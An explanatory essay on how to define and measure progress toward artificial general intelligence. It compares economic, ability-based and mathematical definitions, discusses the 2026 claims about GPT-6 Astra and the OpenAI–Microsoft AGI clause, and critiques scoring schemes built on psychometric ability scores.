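# How to judge progress toward AGI, and whether a research program with a reasonable chance of reaching it exists

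## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical kind of AI system with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a human mind. There are two recurring disputes about it. One is whether AI systems are becoming more generally intelligent or only better at particular tasks. The other is whether anyone has a research program with a reasonable chance of producing AGI. A research program here means a sustained line of work with a goal, a core idea about how to reach it, and a way to tell whether it is succeeding. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and people who decide when and how to work on it rely on answers to both questions.

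Much of the confusion comes from running together three claims:

1. A system did better on a test.
2. The improvement is progress toward AGI.
3. Somebody has a program that is likely to get there.

Each needs its own evidence, and a record score on its own supports only the claim about the test.

### A chess program

Stockfish, a free chess program, regularly wins computer chess championships. In 2026 its developers released version 19 and reported a gain over version 18 of up to 44 points on Elo, the rating scale of competitive chess. Version 18 had gained up to 46 points over version 17. By the standard formula, a player rated $d$ Elo points higher than an opponent can expect to take a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the match points, counting a draw as half a point, so a 44-point lead is a modest edge, worth about 56%. The new version improved on a test, and few claims of improvement in AI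 are this easy to check.

The gain does not bring a machine closer to the breadth of a human mind. The developers gave the program's neural network new inputs that describe pairs of pawns, removed a second, smaller network that had been weakening its play in some positions, and trained on hundreds of billions of chess positions. Version 19 still takes a chess position and returns a move. If the position is malformed, it prints a critical error and quits. Like version 17, it cannot play draughts or answer questions about tax law.

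The project is also not a program for building AGI, because its goal is only chess. It is a very good research program, with a clear goal and a test that quickly shows whether a change helped.

In the 1960s A. S. Kronrod proposed chess as the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is cheap to study and because much of what it teaches about heredity holds for other species. If the analogy had held, a better chess program would have been progress toward general machine intelligence because of the ideas in it. McCarthy (1989), one of the founders of AI research, recalled the proposal and wrote with some disappointment that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had come to resemble a sport and a business. The chess computer Deep Thought had just beaten its first grandmaster, using millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster did.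 McCarthy's review *AI as Sport* (1997) described the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov that year as the culmination of 22 years of engineering and as a major sporting event.

So a gain on a narrow task can count toward AGI if the system becomes broader, or if the work produces a method that carries over to other tasks. Stockfish has not become broader, and there is little sign that its methods have carried over to other tasks. For version 19, its developers borrowed at least one general engineering technique, quantization-aware training, which prepares a neural network to run on low-precision numbers.

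Researchers can also claim a route to AGI with hardly any test results to support it. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book from the 2000s, Pennachin and Goertzel surveyed projects that aimed directly at general intelligence. They conceded that none had been very successful so far, but still gave their own system, the Novamente AI Engine, an excellent chance of reaching the goal. They added that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are very unreliable, and that AGI might come from methods unrelated to any in the book.

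### The basic vocabulary

Narrow AI is a system that is good at one task or a small set of related tasks but cannot apply that skill to other tasks. Examples include the chess engine Stockfish and, from the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems that rank web search results or classify animal species. The report is a February 2026 survey of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks.

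The same glossary defines AGI as a hypothetical system that matches or beats people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing data. This definition does not cover physical tasks. Other definitions use different standards, and the choice among them matters a great deal.

The glossary contrasts AGI with "general-purpose AI", a system that can do a variety of tasks, rather than with narrow AI. A system can be broader than a chess program and still fall far short of a human mind, so showing that it is not narrow does not show that it is AGI. Whether the best current systems are AGI is disputed, since OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was about to. Breadth is also separate from skill. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models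 were general but barely articulate.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A score can overstate ability if the questions, or close copies of them, were in the system's training data, a problem called contamination. Even without contamination, a score may be a poor predictor of how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap".

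A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text by predicting the next word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. The model writes by producing a word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

A narrow training task does not by itself make a narrow system, so one has to look at what the trained system can do. Predicting the next word seems as specific a task as choosing a chess move, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues to Musser that it is special because doing it well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, which makes the range of things one can ask of the model open-ended. Even if his argument is not entirely right, it is enough to rule out judging a system by its training task alone.

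Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It does not include the computation a system uses each time it answers a question, which developers can also increase to get better answers.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones, which makes the rewarded kind more likely. The reward may come from people's judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct.

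Alignment is the tendency of an AI system to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Researchers also use the word for the work of producing that tendency. Alignment in the first sense is separate from ability, so a system can be very capable and badly misaligned, and getting better at tasks does not automatically fix the misalignment.

### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud worried about what would happen to the balance of power once machines could run weapons production and war by themselves. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human intelligence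 in practically any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain, as long as they could replace people in this work. Computers had already taken over many jobs, but armies and arms factories still moved at the pace of people, who get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to cooperate. A general substitute for the human brain would remove that limit.

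AI researchers arrived at the phrase separately a few years later, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives.

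Sources disagree slightly on the dates. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, puts the suggestion in 2001 and notes that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". He dates the book's publication to 2005, a Temple University overview of the field (*Artificial General Intelligence*) dates it to 2006, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* cites it as 2007.

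Pennachin and Goertzel wanted to contrast general intelligence with narrow AI, meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem-proving. They wrote that the vast majority of the field was building such programs. General intelligence had been the field's original aim, but most researchers had given it up as too hard. Much of the work on narrow AI, they argued, assumed that solving small problems in isolation contributes significantly to solving the large one. They thought this was partly true, but less so than people believed, because the best way to build one aspect of a mind alone is often very different from the best way to build it as part of an integrated system. Their argument was about how to do research and did not include a measurement, but it is an early version of the dispute over whether gains on particular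 tasks add up to anything general.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel gives two reasons for not adopting the term. Its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd label for a system like Deep Blue, which played chess very well. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, psychologists' name for a single underlying dimension that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across many mental tests.

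At first, the term "AGI" referred more to a direction of research than to a specific endpoint. The Temple University overview describes a 2006 workshop whose roughly 40 participants did not agree on what AGI was or how to achieve it, but agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole that applies to many situations. In their introduction to a later volume, Wang and Goertzel treated the exact definition of AGI as a question for the field to study.

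Nobody in that group took "general" to mean unlimited. Goertzel holds that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. Pennachin and Goertzel apply this to people too, so human ability is a fairly uneven standard of generality. Most people, for instance, are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much more accurate when the same problem is framed as a familiar social situation.

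The use of the term AGI has since drifted. Goertzel's generation had a separate term, artificial superintelligence, for machines that surpass people. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that many who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Why alignment work depends on both judgements

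Someone deciding whether to do or fund alignment research has to judge both how general recent progress is, which bears on how much time there may be, and whether any research program could plausibly reach AGI, which bears on what there is to work on. Work on aligning AGI may look premature if nobody knows a route to it, since the eventual system might have little in common with anything that exists and researchers would be guessing at its design. If a route is known, researchers can use its features to identify what to align. For example, if a program relies on reinforcement learning, they can study what a system learns when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people wanted. Progress could also be quite general and still stall because it requires an idea nobody has had. There is a case for starting early even when it's doubtful that anyone knows a route, but weighing that case requires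 some view of how large the doubt is.

Reaching that view takes five steps, and their order matters. The first is to define AGI, because a system can meet one definition and fall well short of another. The second is to measure current systems against that definition, looking at their mental abilities, how well they learn something new, and the work they can do. The third is to ask whether the gains are general or a collection of separate improvements, which requires looking at the pattern across many results rather than any single score. Judging the research programs comes fourth, because a record of general progress is among the main evidence in a program's favour. The last step is to set priorities for alignment work, which depend on how soon AGI might arrive and what kind of system it is likely to be.

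## Choosing a definition of AGI to measure against

Defining AGI as "roughly the breadth and level of ability of a human mind" conveys the general idea but is too vague to measure a system against. It leaves open which abilities count, which people to compare the system with and how many failures are allowed. An operational definition settles these points with a stated procedure whose result anyone can check. Researchers and companies have settled them in several incompatible ways.

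### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". On this definition, progress means AI systems do a growing share of paid work better than people, with little supervision.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI for Google DeepMind in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They liked that the definition based on economic value concerns what a system can do rather than how it works, and that money offers a possible yardstick. But they objected that some parts of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They also noted that economic value appears only when somebody deploys the system, so laws or customs could hold back a technically capable machine.

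Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, makes a related objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If so, a system could meet the threshold because wages changed, even if the system itself had not.

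It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues guess that it does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, but that is weak evidence of what a sentence written in 2018 meant. The answer strongly affects whether a system that cannot lay bricks or lift a patient could meet the definition.

Other economic definitions measure a single feat instead of the whole economy. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. These feats are easy to check, but a trading program that could do nothing else might pass Suleyman's test.

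### Breadth and level of performance

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from their review. A useful definition of AGI, they argue, should do the following:

1. Concern what a system can do, not the process inside it. AGI then needs neither consciousness nor human-like thinking.
2. Cover both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them).
3. Include mental tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not require a robot body.
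4. Depend on what the system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it.
5. Use tasks that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score automatically.
6. Mark stages along the way rather than a single finish line.

Their own proposal is a grid with performance in the rows and generality in the columns. The examples are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
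|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None by AI | Calculator software | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
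| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is judged only against that of fluent, literate people. A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* tasks, though it may be much better at a few. In 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall because they were weaker at most other tasks.

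Progress toward AGI on this grid means reaching higher levels in the general column. Stockfish gained 44 Elo points but stayed in the bottom cell of the narrow column.

The grid also helps resolve some arguments that are really about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks. That corresponds to Emerging AGI on the grid. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter nearer to Virtuoso AGI, three rows higher. Someone can therefore consistently agree that language models are AGI in the first sense and deny that they are in the second.

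The grid does not come with a test, however. Morris and colleagues deliberately left open which tasks belong in the set and what proportion a system must pass. Until somebody specifies both, the grid can be used to describe levels of AGI but not to measure whether a system has reached one. Their statements about failure are also in tension. They write that to show a system is not AGI at some level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But they expect the pass mark to be below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. A critic could cite the first statement to treat one failure as decisive, and a developer could cite the second to excuse it.

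### Mental abilities and learning

Other definitions use the human mind as the standard. Roytburg quotes a widely cited version, in which AGI matches or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Researchers who use such a definition score a system separately on abilities such as memory and reasoning, and they count a rise in those scores as progress, especially a rise in the lowest. The scores leave out abilities that people lack, and they don't show whether the system can combine its abilities to finish a piece of work. Morris and colleagues add that tests from human psychology may not measure the same thing in a machine, so researchers have to check them before relying on them.

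François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 to measure learning instead, by how much skill a system gains for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. A system counts as progress if it masters an unfamiliar task with less practice than its predecessors needed. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, similarly tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better.

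Such a measure leaves out what a system already knows. A system that learns slowly but has read most of the chemistry literature can still be very useful or very dangerous.

### Success over all computable tasks

The most mathematical definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence, roughly, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a single number:

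$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is a task that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's intelligence, is the sum of its expected total rewards over all environments in $E$, each weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

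Simpler environments get more weight. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer than another's gets $1/2^{10}$, or 1/1,024, of the weight. A chess engine gets a low score however well it plays, because it collects reward in only a tiny part of $E$, the set of environments. A system would show progress by earning higher reward across a very large and varied sample of tasks without being adjusted for each one.

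This is the only definition here that covers every task in a precise sense, and it does not use people as the standard. But nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer could run, some choice of language puts its score close to the maximum. The formula ignores how much computation the agent uses, and no value of $\Upsilon$ marks human level.

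Researchers have designed practical tests related to it. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, for instance, designed one that generates interactive environments automatically and can compare agents of very different speeds. Anyone who runs such a test still has to choose which environments to generate, so the problem of choosing tasks remains.

### What the evidence on GPT-6 Astra showed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huang was not a neutral judge. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had sold the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February.

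*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compares the public evidence with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It notes that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman used "systems generally smarter than humans", another of OpenAI's phrases, but that phrase sets no threshold. Johnson asks which humans it refers to and what the systems must be smarter at.

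So the definitions have to come from elsewhere, and the evidence bears on them very unevenly.

Astra meets the standard for **Emerging AGI**, but so did ChatGPT in 2023. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Under that definition, AGI arrived before Astra was released.

**Learning efficiency.** Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software around the model). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that AGI had been achieved.

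The evidence does not show that Astra meets the definition of AGI in **OpenAI's charter**. The AGI Society lists scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but these benchmarks sample only some kinds of computer work, and the charter's threshold concerns most of the economy.

Huang did not mention his billion-dollar-company test in September. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until somebody does it.

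The economist Basil Halperin proposes a test based on real interest rates. If investors expected AI to speed up economic growth dramatically, these rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Astra clearly failed this test, since its release barely moved rates. But the test measures only what investors expect, and they may be wrong about the technology or doubt that its benefits will spread quickly.

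Halperin also told Roytburg that AI has "absolutely" not reached the standard of a well-educated adult, and described spending three hours supervising a model as it moved playlists from iTunes to Spotify. But the model was GPT-5.6, not Astra. The AGI Society notes that Astra has not been tested directly on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Even for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

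**Competent AGI.** Nobody has tested this, because there is no agreed set of tasks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. His prediction may well be right, but a few such failures would not rule out Competent AGI if the pass mark is below 100%.

The most concrete of the proposed tests is a bet. At the end of 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks and wrote that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Gary Marcus is a prominent sceptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects rapid progress. The tasks fall into three groups by difficulty:

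- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
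- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide whether the tasks are feasible by the end of 2027 with modest resources, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

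The threshold is much higher than it looks, because only six tasks are in the two easier groups and a system therefore needs at least two from the hardest group. One of those could be translating proofs, but another would have to be a Pulitzer-calibre body of writing, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Hardly any humans could pass. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* rightly objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Passing would be impressive evidence of generality, but a system with human-level ability could still fail.

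On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026), a party to the bet, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. Within days, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had put the proof into computer-checkable form. The solution is a serious candidate for the discovery task. Astra's work on the proof shows part of what the translation task requires, though the judges require success on all 20 papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics.

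The two results also came from different models. As the AGI Society points out, abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. That is a serious gap when judging whether Astra is AGI, but it matters much less when judging what OpenAI can now do.

Disagreement over whether AGI has arrived does not prove that it hasn't, because people who define AGI differently may go on disagreeing however good the systems become. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that it does, since actually reaching AGI would end the disagreement.

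### When the definition was in a contract

For years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its largest backer, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the changes to this arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

The 2019 contract used the charter's definition almost word for word. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Willison objects that a contract needs something more concrete than the charter's wording.

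Under a 2023 agreement reported by The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profit is much easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it hardly measures intelligence. A narrow system could meet the threshold by designing one extremely profitable drug, while a general system could miss it because competitors had driven prices down.

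In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply, so it left the problem of defining AGI to the panel.

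In February 2026 both companies said that the contractual definition was unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, under which the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any connection to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

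So two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a description, a profit figure and a panel, and then settled on dates. They may have had other commercial reasons, and OpenAI's stated aim was certainty, but the switch to dates still suggests that AGI makes a poor trigger for a binding commitment. A government that wanted a safety rule to take effect "when AGI arrives" would face the same difficulty, and developers would have a strong incentive to dispute the date.

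### The case for dropping AGI as a target

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) goes further, arguing that the goal itself, rather than the lack of a right definition, makes it harder to choose good goals. The paper gives six reasons. People who want different things appear to agree because they use the same word. The target is vague enough that almost any result can count as support, which encourages bad science. The goal also makes a choice about values look like a technical matter. Some goals win because money and circumstance favour them rather than because they are worthwhile. A promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for and whom it should serve. Finally, the pursuit of AGI excludes communities and disciplines that ought to have a say. The paper recommends pursuing several more specific goals at once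 and including a wider group of people in choosing them.

The events of 2026 fit much of this argument. Brockman and Huang declared that AGI had been reached, or nearly reached, without defining it. Information Age reports that Altman has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

The best reply is that we can tell which direction AGI lies in without defining it exactly. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made this point in June 2026 by comparing it to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving Denver does not need to know where the Bay Area officially ends, because every plausible boundary lies to the west. Similarly, a system that can learn new jobs, plan for weeks and do scientific research is closer to AGI than a chess engine is under any of the definitions above, and people can prepare for AGI without agreeing on exactly where it begins.

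The comparison is limited because boundaries matter more as one gets closer. San Francisco and San Jose are in the same direction from Denver, but in opposite directions from a town between them. Astra is close enough to some definitions for this to be a practical problem. A lab could raise its models' scores on office work without improving how efficiently they learn, or the reverse. Irving's reply therefore justifies using "AGI" to describe a broad trend, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that the term is too vague for choosing research goals or setting a threshold.

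### Choosing by the decision

The definition of AGI should fit the decision it will inform. An official planning for unemployment should use an economic definition and count deployed systems, because a capability that nobody uses displaces no workers. A scientist who wants to know whether a new training method produces better learners should measure learning efficiency. Two companies writing a contract should probably use a date instead of a definition of AGI.

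For alignment, the relevant abilities are those that change how dangerous a system is or how hard it is for people to oversee. Morris and colleagues name several that a benchmark might include, such as deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry. It also matters whether a system can work for long periods without supervision, break into computer systems, recognise when it is being tested and carry out AI research. A system could be strong in all of these and still fail the part of the Marcus–Brundage test that involves understanding the jokes in a film, but that failure would not make it safer.

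The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, and an average over all abilities would hide that order. They also treat autonomy as a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone, because developers can choose to give a capable system less freedom than it could use.

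Astra's release also included news of this kind, but it got less attention than the word AGI. Marcus passed on a report that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones, although it also seemed easier to align. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Whether he is right does not depend on whether Astra is AGI.

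## Scoring a system against human mental abilities

One way to check whether an AI system matches a well-educated adult is to use the tests that psychologists give adults. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the sceptic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the tests.

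That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It classifies human mental abilities based on about a century of factor analysis. In a factor analysis, researchers give many tests to many people and work out which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating a list of digits also tend to be good at reordering one, researchers attribute both skills to one underlying ability.

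*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) explains that the map has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a short sequence. These group into broad abilities such as memory, reasoning and speed, and the general factor, *g*, is at the top. Nearly all the major IQ tests have adopted this scheme over the past three decades, though psychologists still dispute parts of it.

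### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so that 100 means AGI. They left out physical skills such as movement and touch. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Know what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
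| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
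| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some sources give GPT-5 a total of 58 instead of 57 because they score its working memory one point higher. The detailed sub-scores for working memory add up to 4, which gives the total of 57 shown on the project's website. One version of the paper lists 5 in its summary table, which gives 58.

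A profile like GPT-5's is called jagged because it is very high in some areas and very low in others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and no points for storing new memories. It earned all 4 of its retrieval points for producing ideas fluently, and none of the 4 points available for not making things up.

Scoring requires more judgment than the table suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient. This approach makes it harder for a developer to raise a score by training on the questions, but two careful graders could reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that, and expect people to publish their own estimates and argue about them.

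The website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the project still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and there appears to be no published scoring of GPT-6 Astra or any other 2026 model. At least the score for on-the-spot reasoning is probably well out of date, because it covers the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry on the second version of the puzzles scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. It matters more whether the zero for memory storage has also changed, but the published scores don't show this.

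### How much a zero should count

Hendrycks and colleagues add up a system's scores on separate abilities, so strength in one can make up for the complete absence of another. They note that a system could score 90% while storing no long-term memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. This way of scoring doesn't fit their own comparison of a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts.

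Fourati proposes to fix this by changing the average. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the generalised mean is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. With $p=-1$, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati's measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from $-1$ to $1$.

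Starting from the version of the scores that adds up to 58, Fourati gets these results:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 now looks much further from AGI. But the 16 should raise suspicion, because a geometric mean with a zero in it is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, $\varepsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's geometric mean is then

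$$(0.9\times1\times1\times0.7\times0.5\times\varepsilon\times0.4\times0.4\times0.6\times0.3)^{1/10}=(0.009072\,\varepsilon)^{1/10}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one millionth, this comes to 0.157, or 16%. If GPT-5 instead gets one point out of 100 for long-term memory storage, the result is 39%. Fourati's main text uses the same $\varepsilon$ but describes the scores as running from 0 to 100, which would give about 10%. So the geometric mean can be 10%, 16% or 39% without any change in GPT-5's abilities.

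The average over the whole range has the same problem to a lesser degree. With a floor of one point out of 100, it rises from 24 to about 36.

Fourati also imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score is 30 out of 100 instead of 0. This would raise the geometric mean from 16 to 55, which Fourati takes as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest abilities bring disproportionate gains. But well over half of that rise comes from the first of the 30 points, and a system that remembers 1% of what a person would is hardly more useful than one that remembers nothing.

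Fourati supports the 24% score by pointing out that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things. A competition entry has since scored 91% on those puzzles, but that does not mean it is 91% of the way to a human mind.

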